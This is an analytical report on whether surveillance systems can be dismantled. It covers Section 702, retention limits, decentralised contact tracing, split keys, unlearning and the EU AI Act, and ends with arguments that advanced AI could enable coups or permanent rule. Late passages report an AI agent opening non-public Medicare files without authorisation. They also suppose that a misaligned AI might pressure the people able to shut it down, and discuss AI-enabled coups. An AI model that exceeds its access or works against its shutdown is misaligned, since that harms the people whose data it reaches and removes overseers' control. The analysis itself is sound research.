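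Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. Existing orders last until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so agencies could continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). By mid-July, lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported. Clayton, by then confirmed as director, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

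The precedent is Section 702's predecessor, a temporary 2007 law that expired in February 2008. The special court held that orders already issued to companies under that law remained valid, and Congress passed Section 702 that July.

The real test comes in March 2027, when, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target under the older parts of FISA, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the court's 11 judges had to approve all 349,823 targets one by one, each would have almost 32,000 applications a year, or about 87 a day. A true expiry would therefore end most of this collection, unless the government found another route. In June two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

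*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters of warrantless surveillance were trying to renew it through the annual defence bill before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably demand changes was due to take its seats. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled the matter. More than two dozen groups objected in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, arguing that reform was more urgent because AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data.

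### How often expiry dates end a power

A sunset clause shifts the need for a majority from a power's opponents to its supporters. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting a power, independently of one another. A permanent power is repealed only if all three oppose it (ignoring veto overrides), which has a probability of 2.7%. An expiring power is renewed only if all three support it, which has a probability of 34%, so it should lapse about two times in three.

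Lapses are much rarer than that in practice. The broadest evidence comes from American state governments, which began setting expiry dates for whole agencies in the late 1970s. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, looked at about 1,500 of the resulting reviews in 1982 and found that legislatures had closed roughly one agency in five and changed about a third. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 36 states had adopted such laws and that about a third of those had since repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work. The agencies reviewed included many minor licensing boards whose closure few people would notice, so intelligence powers probably lapse less often.

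The Patriot Act provides a small sample of surveillance powers that were set to expire. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on 16 of the act's provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two, including Section 215, new dates. Those two lapsed in 2020, after more than 18 years. Legislatures may also restore powers that have lapsed. Canada let powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning expire in 2007, and its parliament brought them back in 2013.

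The calculation is wrong because the three decisions aren't independent and because legislators seldom choose simply between renewing a power and letting it expire. A senator who dislikes warrantless searches may vote to renew the whole power in return for a new rule on approvals. Sunset clauses have therefore changed the terms of surveillance more often than they have ended it. They also give opponents their best chance to end it, and in 2026 one led to a lapse that a repeal vote was unlikely to achieve.

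### Whether survivors are useful or well defended

These systems may survive because they are useful, or because the agencies and suppliers that benefit from them defend them. Officials' praise doesn't show which explanation is right, because we would expect it in either case. A report by the House Intelligence Committee (2023) collected statements that Section 702 had disrupted plots and saved lives. The government also says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. That figure measures how much the briefing's writers use the data, but they might have learned some of the same facts another way.

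Germany had no general data retention after March 2010, so its justice ministry asked the Max Planck Institute for criminal law to study the effects. The institute found no sign that police were solving a smaller share of crimes. But investigators described individual cases that missing records had hindered, and the institute warned that the statistics were too poor for a firm answer. If retention helped only a few hundred cases among millions, national figures would not show it.

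The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified files, reported in 2014 that it could not find one threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In 2020 the board reported that the narrower replacement programme had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA stopped using the replacement because it was not useful enough, but the administration still asked for the power to be permanent. Fear of blame may explain this request better than the programme's results do, since an official who gives up a power will look careless if an attack follows, even if the power would not have prevented it.

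In 2023, a majority of the same board concluded that the Section 702 programme was valuable overall, but that the government had shown far less value in its searches for Americans. By 2025, those searches had fallen to 6% of their 2022 level, if the FBI's counts are right. An outside reviewer could compare the FBI's investigations before and after the drop to see whether it missed more threats. A clear rise would support the claim that the searches were useful, while no change would suggest that most of them had been unnecessary.

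Two kinds of evidence would help show whether these systems survive because they are useful or because institutions defend them. If an agency had to pay for a system from its own budget, in place of staff or vehicles, its choice would show how much it valued the results. Lobbying records would show whether a system's survival correlates more closely with suppliers' spending than with reviewers' findings. Neither is readily available for most of these systems, so the evidence supports only a mixed conclusion. Usefulness probably explains much of the support for Section 702's foreign collection, and institutional defence explains more of the effort to keep the telephone records.

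### What went and what stayed

| System | Legal power | Data | Equipment and links | Staff and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British identity register | Repealed, except for false-document offences and passport checks | Destroyed | Disks shredded; links for passport checks kept | Passport agency and its supplier group continued |
| TraceTogether | Police use limited in 2021 | Deleted in 2023, except for one murder case | App and tokens withdrawn from use | Public agencies behind it continued |
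| EU data retention | EU duty annulled; many national laws continued or returned | Some companies deleted it; others went on storing it | Mostly stayed with the companies | Stayed with companies and police |
| US telephone records | Bulk power ended in 2015; narrower one lapsed in 2020 | NSA deleted its records from 2015 to 2018; companies kept theirs | Bulk transfers to the NSA ended | NSA continued |
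| Total Information Awareness | Funding banned, except for some foreign intelligence tools | It was a research project, with no national database to delete | Software moved to other programmes | Some contractors moved with it |
| Section 702 | Lapsed, with existing orders valid to March 2027 | No general deletion | Still in use | Still at work |

Data were easiest to remove when one body held them and few others depended on them, as with the British register, TraceTogether and the 30 days of footage held for a city that cancelled its Flock contract. Data were much harder to remove when companies had their own reasons to keep them. Legal powers fell between the two in difficulty, because courts and legislatures ended them but usually left exceptions, older powers or room for a replacement.

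Links and skills lasted longest. An analyst who has learned to trace a network of callers still knows how after the law changes, and software can move to another office under a new name. Better AI makes a system easier to restart, because a government would need fewer trained analysts and could buy AI to interpret the data. It would still need the data itself, so deleting a register is a much stronger barrier than letting a legal power lapse while the records remain.

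These removals mostly protected citizens. Britain kept biometric cards for foreigners, Congress exempted foreign intelligence tools from its ban on Total Information Awareness, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that even the proposed warrant rule would cover only searches for Americans. Foreigners can't vote in these countries, so legislators lose few votes by leaving them out.

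This evidence covers only what became public, so a removal could appear as a success in the table even though a secret programme had replaced the system. In 2011, the NSA ended a programme that collected Americans' email records in bulk, and officials later said it had stopped for operational reasons. In 2015, *The New York Times* obtained an inspector general's report that gave another reason, which was that the agency could get much of the same information from collection abroad and from Section 702.

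## Designs and rules intended to keep systems reversible

Attempts to dismantle a surveillance system went best when one body held the data and few others relied on the system. Engineers and legislators have tried to create those conditions in advance by limiting what a system can store, link, answer or learn. These limits usually work while the operator accepts them. They are harder to maintain when the operator is a government that wants to remove them, and the earlier calculation of the value of reversibility depended on that case.

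### Collecting less and deleting sooner

The surest safeguard is still not to record anything, because a government that later wants footage must buy cameras, install them in public and wait for them to record it.

If an operator does record data, the next safeguard is to keep it only briefly. The table applies several real retention limits to a hypothetical state whose licence-plate readers make a million readings a day.

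| Retention rule | Readings available to search at any time |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes, unless the car is wanted (New Hampshire) | about 2,000 |
| 21 days (Washington, Virginia) | 21 million |
| 30 days (Oregon) | 30 million |
| Up to 150 days (Arkansas, for state agencies) | 150 million |
| One year | 365 million |

If a surveillance system records each car's location twice a day on average, a 30-day archive holds about 60 readings per car and a one-year archive holds about 730. Deleting readings after 30 days doesn't make drivers anonymous, because 60 readings can still show where a driver probably lives and works. But it does prevent a later government, or a later AI model, from using the archive to find out who drove to a political meeting months earlier.

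Most of these limits are recent. Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Washington's law also restricts police use of the cameras to purposes such as investigating felonies and finding stolen vehicles and missing people. According to the American Immigration Council, the ACLU of Washington considered 21 days a compromise that barely improved on the existing 30. Virginia's governor wanted 30 days instead of 21, but the state's House rejected his changes by 47 votes to 46, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. News From The States reports the Arkansas limit and adds that private camera owners there must delete their data after 60 days.

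Police lose some evidence when records are kept only briefly, because some crimes come to light late. If half of the plate readings that detectives ask for are less than ten days old, half of the rest are less than twenty, and so on, a 30-day archive would cover seven requests in eight. Covering the eighth by keeping a full year would mean storing twelve times as many records. Real requests may follow another pattern, but a police force could check its own search logs to find out. Very few stored records concern wanted cars. California's state auditor found in 2020 that 99.9% of the 320 million plate images held by Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a wanted list when the camera recorded them.

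Preserving particular records on request can reduce this drawback. Under the ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), a preservation request lapses if nobody applies for a court order within seven days or if the court refuses to grant one.

A government can switch off automatic deletion in an afternoon, but it can't recover what the system has already deleted. If it takes over a system that deletes records after 30 days, it must wait another 335 days for a full year of records, which it would have on the first day if the system kept them for a year. The 335-day wait gives courts, journalists and voters time to notice that deletion has stopped. There is no wait if another agency has been saving copies.

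Oregon tried to give people outside the police a way to enforce its rules. Route Fifty's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026) reports that residents can sue companies that sell or improperly use the data. This helps if the police ignore the law, but not if the legislature repeals it.

### Contact tracing without a central list

In spring 2020 governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In the main proposals, each phone would use Bluetooth to broadcast short-lived identifiers and would store those it received from nearby phones. Engineers disagreed about who should create the identifiers and who should match them. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) described a decentralised design, DP-3T, and compared it with centralised ones such as the system behind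 Singapore's TraceTogether.

| Step | Centralised design | DP-3T |
|---|---|---|
| Creating identifiers | A server creates them and can link them to each user's account | Each phone creates its own from a secret random number |
| Two people meet | Each phone stores the other's identifiers | The same |
| One tests positive | The user uploads the identifiers received from other people | The user uploads the secret number behind their own identifiers |
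| Matching | The server works out whose phones were nearby | Every phone downloads the secret numbers and checks its own list |
| Warning | The server or health officials notify the contacts, or their phones ask the server | The phone warns its owner, and officials learn of it only if the owner calls them |

In the simplest version of DP-3T, a phone uses a hash function to calculate each day's secret number from the previous day's. The function is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. From the secret number, the phone derives the day's identifiers, 96 of them if they change every 15 minutes. If Anna tests positive and uploads Monday's number, any phone can recompute her identifiers from Monday onwards, but nobody can work back to Sunday's. Ben sat beside her on Tuesday's train, so his phone finds a match and warns him. Anna's phone then picks a new random number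 so nobody can use the old one to follow her. Apple and Google built a very similar system into their phones, with a fresh random number every day.

If 10,000 people test positive and each has been near 100 others, a centralised contact-tracing server can collect up to a million links between people. The DP-3T server holds 10,000 secret numbers with dates, about 340 kilobytes, and no record of contacts between people. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) points out that in PEPP-PT, a centralised European proposal, anyone with the server's keys could track every registered user.

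DP-3T gives infected users less protection from other members of the public. Someone who notes when and where their phone received each identifier may be able to work out which acquaintance was infected. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concluded that the protocol revealed too much about infected people. Troncoso and colleagues offered versions that reveal less but make phones download more data.

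### What health authorities lost

Officials could not use the decentralised contact-tracing apps to telephone an infected person's contacts or to find a restaurant where twenty people had caught the virus. *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* lists demographics, times and places among the information that governments could not analyse.

Finland's COVID-19 exposure notification app reached its target of 40% of the population within three months. *Implementing and Maintaining a SARS-CoV-2 Exposure Notification Application for Mobile Phones* (Pihlajamäki, Wickström and colleagues, 2023), written from inside the project, reports that some health workers were disappointed because the app did nothing to support their own tracing. The team also struggled to tell how well the app worked, and recommends that future apps at least count the warnings they generate. The team believes that strong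 privacy increased uptake, but suspects that Finns trusted their government enough to have shared more data. Some of the app's problems were unrelated to privacy. Health staff had to issue the codes that infected users needed to warn others by hand, and fell behind when cases rose.

The COVID-19 app in England and Wales used the Apple-Google system and still seems to have prevented many infections. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues estimated in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023) that its warnings averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. The range is wide partly because the app collected so little data. The researchers had to assume, for example, that a warning led people to cut risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and by 40% afterwards.

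*Privacy versus Public Health* argues that a centralised app that also accepted reports before a confirmed test could have been more effective. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) said in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. But Singapore also differed from England in its rules, case numbers and participation rates, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the app's design.

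### Who could override the design

Britain first tried a centralised contact-tracing app. In Digital Health's *Privacy risks of contact-tracing app exist ‘in theory’, cyber expert says* (2020), the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accepted that somebody could "in theory" re-identify some users, but said this would require changing the app and adding a lot of other data, which the health service did not allow. So the protection depended on the operator's own rule. Fortune (2021) reports that Britain dropped the app because it kept going to sleep when not in active use, which developers could fix only with the phone companies' help.

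In April 2021, as pubs reopened outdoors, officials wanted the replacement app to use infected people's venue check-ins to alert others who had been there. Apple and Google blocked the update because their rules banned apps from sharing location data with health authorities, according to ITPro's *Apple and Google block NHS COVID-19 app update*. Two foreign companies had overruled a government with a legitimate purpose. Privacy advocates saw the companies' power as the lesser of two evils, Fortune reports. That power was also limited, since Scotland already collected venue histories through a separate app.

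Police can still obtain data stored on phones. In Singapore, officers could use their ordinary powers to ask users to upload their TraceTogether records, GPB reported. In the simplest version of DP-3T, police who seized two phones could in principle test whether they had been close together in the previous 14 days. That might confirm a meeting between two existing suspects, but it wouldn't give the police a list of everyone either suspect had met.

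### Answering questions without handing over records

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, apply a similar idea to data in general. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces set standards about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can signal that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

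Ordinary sharing makes this hard. Anyone who receives a copy can reuse it, a video of one suspect also shows the passers-by, and an inspector who examines records for abuse becomes another person who could abuse them. Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts. For a police search for 500 stolen cars among a million plate readings, they would work roughly like this:

- Input privacy: a computer compares the two lists in encrypted form, so its operator sees neither.
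- Output privacy: the police receive the matches and can't infer anything about the other cars.
- Input verification: each camera signs its readings, which exposes false ones.
- Output verification: an auditor confirms that the computer ran the approved search, without seeing the readings.
- Flow governance: the police can't change the rules of the search alone, because a court holds part of the key.

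The main tool for output privacy in statistics is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. A number, ε, limits the effect of any one person's record, so that no answer is more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. At ε = 0.1, that is at most about 11% more likely. The limits add up over repeated questions, so after 50 such answers the combined result could be up to 148 times as likely with the record as without it. Someone has to stop the questions before the guarantee becomes that weak, and a government that runs the system can decide not to.

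Multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Employers in Boston have used it repeatedly since the 2010s to measure wage gaps by race and gender. But such methods suit narrow questions fixed in advance, while newer AI appeals to agencies because it can handle open-ended ones. Running a large model on encrypted video would also take far more computing than matching licence plates.

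### Destroying the key

Encryption can also make deletion more reliable. The plate-reader system could encrypt each day's readings under a separate key and destroy the key after 30 days. Every encrypted copy of that day's readings would then become unreadable, including forgotten back-ups. The operator has to erase only the 32-byte key, but must be sure that nobody has copied it or saved a decrypted version of the readings.

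Researchers have also tried to make keys expire without relying on the operator. Vanish, a 2009 system, scattered pieces of each key across a file-sharing network whose computers regularly discard old data. Within a year, another team showed that an attacker could cheaply collect the pieces before they disappeared.

A more common approach is to divide a key among custodians, such as the police, a court and a privacy regulator. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of pressuring each custodian into an improper search, and each custodian has a 5% chance of being unavailable when police urgently need a lawful search.

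| Key holders who must agree | Chance that an improper search succeeds | Chance that an urgent lawful search fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, with no others | 30% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 2.7% | 14% |

Requiring all three custodians gives much stronger protection but would delay one kidnapping investigation in seven. The figures assume that the custodians act independently, but one new law could compel all three. A custodian in another country would be harder to compel, but few police forces would accept one.

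### When privacy techniques justify more collection

*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) argues that privacy techniques such as encrypted matching can expand surveillance even when they work perfectly. Its main example is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard sold Google customer data so that Google could see whether its advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said that encryption prevented either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. The paper argues that security and commercial concerns might once have stopped companies from combining such data, and that encrypted matching removed that obstacle. Many privacy laws cover only data that can identify someone, so a company may also escape legal duties by never seeing names.

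A government could make a similar argument. Courts restricted immigration officials' access to tax and Medicaid records because agencies had handed the records over. An agency that received only the result of an encrypted match might claim that nobody had disclosed a record, even though the match could lead to the same arrest.

Trask and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2020. They called the tools "morally agnostic" and warned that a company could use perfectly encrypted data to manipulate its users. In their view, the techniques can enforce a rule about information, but people still have to choose a good rule. Yew and colleagues accept that the techniques can serve the public. In the Boston study, the organisers announced the exact calculations in advance, and employers chose to contribute.

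The disagreement is largely about what would happen without encrypted matching. An encrypted match exposes less than pooling the raw records, but it creates a new link if the records would otherwise have stayed apart. Yew and colleagues suggest building systems that limit how often, for how long and for what calculations anyone can use the data. They would also extend legal duties to cover everyone a system affects, whether or not its data identify them.

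### Deleting models and making them forget

Deleting records does not remove what a model has learned from them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore ordered companies to delete models as well. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data to profile voters, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete customers' images and the algorithms it had developed from them, and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

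Deleting a whole model is thorough, but it also destroys everything the model learned lawfully. This matters little for a small face matcher and a lot for a general model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning tries to remove only the effect of particular data. The exact method is to train the model again without them. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model, and recent tests suggest that they often hide knowledge instead of removing it:

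- Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, report that existing methods often leave knowledge inside a language model that somebody can recover. Their own method reduces this.
- *The Unseen Threat* (2026) tested small image classifiers. After changes to the pictures too slight to see, about 11% of the supposedly forgotten images in one dataset and 8% in another were still recognisable to the model.
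- *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models with more leftover knowledge were easier to attack, in tests of models with up to 7 billion parameters. An auditor could therefore use the leftover knowledge as a warning sign.

None of these tests used a police face-recognition system, so the percentages don't apply to one. Even perfect unlearning would change only the copy the auditor inspects, and an operator that wanted the old abilities back could load an earlier copy. The FTC has authority over businesses but not police forces or intelligence agencies, so it can't order a government to delete its own model.

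### European rules on suppliers and biometrics

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud supplier. A contract can't require more than two months' notice, and the supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. The supplier may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and may not charge for it after that. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting more of them.

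These rules reduce only part of the switching cost. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes costs €5,000. The hospital in the earlier example would save that fee but still need more than a year of a technician's time to rebuild its 15 connections. Like other ways of lowering switching costs, the Data Act does not help citizens whose government is happy with its current system.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with surveillance. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, with three exceptions:

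- searching for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security or defence.

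Police may still run face recognition on recorded footage. The Act treats this as high-risk, requires a link to a crime or a missing person, and generally requires approval within 48 hours. But the EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027. The strictest rule therefore covers live cameras, while analysis of recorded footage, which gains most from better models and long retention, has weaker limits that don't yet apply.

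Hungary tested the ban almost at once, when its parliament passed a law in March 2025 that prohibited Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Legal campaigners argued that this broke the AI Act. Hungary could not repeal the Act on its own, but the EU relies mainly on national authorities to enforce it, and a case brought by the Commission can take years. A very large crowd joined the Budapest march that June despite a police ban.

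### If the operating government wants the safeguard gone

The safeguards below run roughly from the hardest for such a government to undo to the easiest.

| Safeguard | What the government would have to do | Main cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting; deleting data or their only key | It can't recover the past, and must start collecting again | Lost evidence in cases that come to light late |
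| Decentralised contact tracing | Persuade or compel Apple and Google, or get people to install another app | No list of contacts to call; little data for evaluation |
| Split keys and limited queries | Win over the custodians, or find a readable copy | Delays; no open-ended searches |
| AI Act limits | Use an exception, claim national security, or defy the EU and wait | Fewer live searches; time spent on approvals |
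| State plate-reader laws | Win a vote in the legislature | Lost evidence; limits on sharing |
| Unlearning, or deleting a model | Keep an earlier copy, or train again on surviving data | Loss of lawful abilities along with unlawful ones |
| Data Act switching rights | Nothing, since they don't limit surveillance | Almost none for the customer |

The ranking depends on who operates the system. A state law strongly limits a town's police department, which can't repeal it, but only weakly limits the legislature that passed it. The safeguards near the top also restrict governments with good intentions. Britain's health officials couldn't add venue alerts during a pandemic, and a detective investigating a six-week-old murder can't search readings that the system deleted after three weeks.

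## Arguments about much more capable AI

There are no data on what a government would do with AGI. Philosophers and economists have instead built a chain of argument by which today's surveillance systems could help somebody rule permanently. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI makes it cheap to monitor everyone.
2. Systems built now bring such monitoring sooner, or make it less visible.
3. People in power can use the monitoring to stay there.
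4. Their hold on power can become permanent.

The four premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. The premises also support different parts of the argument. Permanent rule might be possible even if systems built now had no effect on it, but then a city council's decision to buy or reject license plate readers wouldn't affect the outcome.

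### What it would cost to watch everyone

*AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme case in which each person has a separate AI system, as capable as a human guard, watching them all the time. Renting eight powerful Nvidia chips, which together probably do at least as much calculation as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one watcher would cost $87,600 a year. Watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output.

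The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, the bill would fall to about $19 trillion in two decades, and at the fastest, to $2.3 trillion in one. The trend may not continue because current chips are approaching physical limits, though AGI could speed up the search for better hardware.

A government could also settle for much less than a full-time human-level guard. At the 10 cents an hour that Stanley gave for video analysis in 2025, software could watch one person around the clock for about $880 a year, or 50 million people for $44 billion. The government could also watch most people lightly and a few thousand closely. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution that already dominated the world might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to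 settle space.

The premise of cheap monitoring has the most support of the four, because prices have already fallen so far. False alarms still burden a police force that has to check each one. A regime willing to arrest people on suspicion can skip the checking, so false alarms limit it less.

### Whether today's systems would matter

An AI that could run a police state could presumably also help build one. If it can design, manufacture and install new sensors within months, a dictator gains little from cameras bought in 2026. Those cameras may be obsolete by then, and most adults already carry a phone with a microphone and a location sensor.

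The strength of this objection depends on timing. If the group with the best AI has a two-year lead over its rivals and needs 18 months to build a surveillance network, it can use the network for only six months of that lead. A group that inherits a network can use it for the full two years. If AI can build the network in three weeks, inheriting one gives almost no advantage. Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence predicts that AGI will drive many such technologies forward over years or decades, which would leave time for existing systems to matter.

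Existing systems have some advantages that building new ones quickly wouldn't remove. New cameras can't record past events, and installing them attracts more attention than changing the software behind old ones. The premise is therefore more plausible for stored data and for secretly repurposing existing systems than for equipment.

### Staying in power

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that surveillance has much effect on how long a dictatorship lasts. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), he examines how the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Hitler's fell because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, despite famines that killed millions, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control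 of his moderate reforms.

These reformers were senior party members, and street cameras would not have exposed them. Caplan concludes that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". He worries more about technologies that solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that reveal secret sceptics, genetic tests for loyalty, or treatments that keep the leader alive.

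AI may blur Caplan's distinction, because software that reads officials' messages could work a little like his brain scan. In a party with 1,000 senior members, 20 of them secret reformers, software that flags 80% of the reformers and 10% of everyone else would flag 16 reformers and 98 loyal members. A dictator who dismissed all 114 would leave four reformers among 886 members. If each new leader is chosen at random from the senior members, the chance of getting a reformer falls from 2% to about 0.5%. Over ten successions, the chance of at least one reformer falls from 18% to about 4%, if the party repeats the purge each time.

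That would make the regime noticeably more stable, and it requires records on a few thousand officials instead of cameras on every street. But one reformer in the right job may be enough to undermine that stability, and ambitious reformers who know about the software will learn to write like loyalists.

Caplan has little evidence, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging, often to people around them.

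*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could change struggles for power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, for example, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems could replace some of the people a coup depends on. The paper describes three ways this might happen. A leader could openly deploy AI that obeys only him. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that an army or government then adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

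A coup that needs 50 officers, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying, has about a 0.5% chance that all of them do. If AI takes over most of the work and the plotters need only five officers, the chance is 59%. (Real officers watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent.)

Existing infrastructure would also matter most in a coup. Plotters may have only days to find opponents before those opponents hide or organise, so they would have to use the cameras, plate readers and phone records already in place, even if an AI could build a better network in six months.

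Police AI in China seems to dampen unrest, which gives some support to the idea that monitoring helps rulers. But this evidence is about protests, not rivals inside the government.

Opponents would also react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI and hardly resist. These scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also organise, argue and push back. Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. The paper is about gradual loss of control to AI, but its criticism applies equally to a dictatorship that grows slowly. Dozens of American cities dropped their licence plate readers in 2026 because residents feared what the government would do with them. Such resistance has less chance of stopping a coup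 that takes only a week.

### When the user is an AI system

So far, people or governments have done the surveillance. In 2026 an agent made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files without authorisation on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This shows that an AI system can itself be the unauthorised user of a government's systems. One event doesn't show how often this happens, and opening files is very different from trying to hold power.

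AI systems can also read records much faster than human intruders can. An official who misuses a database and reads 100 records a day would take 27 years to read a million. Software that reads one a second would finish in less than 12 days. An auditor who checks the access logs once a month might catch the official early on, but the software could finish between checks.

The larger worry is an AI system with goals of its own, which might use merged records to identify or pressure the people who could shut it down. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if developers never learn to give AI reliable goals but keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI could end up ruling in place of any human dictator. An AI capable of that might not need a government's databases, so those databases matter most for systems that can misuse them but still need them.

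Some safeguards work less well against a much more capable AI than against a person. The threat of prison may deter a corrupt official but would not obviously deter software. Deleting records and limiting how many each account can open protect against both.

### From a long hold to a permanent one

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that every totalitarian regime so far has ended or changed through outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in its values. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four causes of past instability and argues that AGI could remove them. Surveillance would help directly with only two of these causes.

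| Why regimes have ended or changed | How AGI might remove the cause | What surveillance would add |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies, or the example of richer and freer countries | One power dominates the world | Little |
| Leaders age and die | AI systems keep the original goals, or medicine ends ageing | Little |
| New technology helps new values to spread, as printing helped Protestantism | Society runs out of major inventions, or the regime halts research | Finding forbidden research |
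| Soldiers or citizens rebel | AI systems replace soldiers and officials | Finding plots early |

Replacing the officials isn't enough if the replacements' goals gradually change. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore describes a regime that stores its rules in an AI system and keeps copies in many places. The regime starts a fresh copy to rule on each hard question, so the original system could still decide cases a thousand years later. Other copies test the systems in use and reset any that have drifted. The paper argues that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate this kind of drift. This is a claim about feasibility, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to try it.

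A regime would not need all of this at the start. In his Forethought essay, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the process "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. After ten such stages they would have ruled for 10,230 years.

Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. The table gives the chance that the regime is still in power.

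| Risk of losing power in each stage | After 5 stages (310 years) | After 10 stages (10,230 years) | After 17 stages (1.3 million years) | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 59% | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| Falls slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 79% | 74% | 70% | 0% |
| Halves each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime can last forever only if the risks of all the stages add up to a finite total. When the risk halves at each stage, the total never passes 20%. In the case where the risk falls slowly, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that the regime would probably last more than a million years.

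Even a steady 10% risk per stage is a favorable assumption for the regime. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so a steady risk per stage means the yearly risk keeps halving, from about 1% in the first stage to about 1 in 50,000 in the tenth. If the yearly risk stayed at its initial level, the regime's chance of lasting just a century would be 35%, the same as its chance of lasting ten thousand years under the steady risk per stage.

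The calculation fails if rulers face a danger they can't reduce. If one kind of accident or war had a fixed 0.1% chance each year of bringing them down, the chance of avoiding it for 10,230 years would be about 1 in 28,000. The argument therefore works only if rulers keep finding and removing causes of failure, including causes nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this, such as better prediction and an end to disruptive inventions, but no regime has ever done it.

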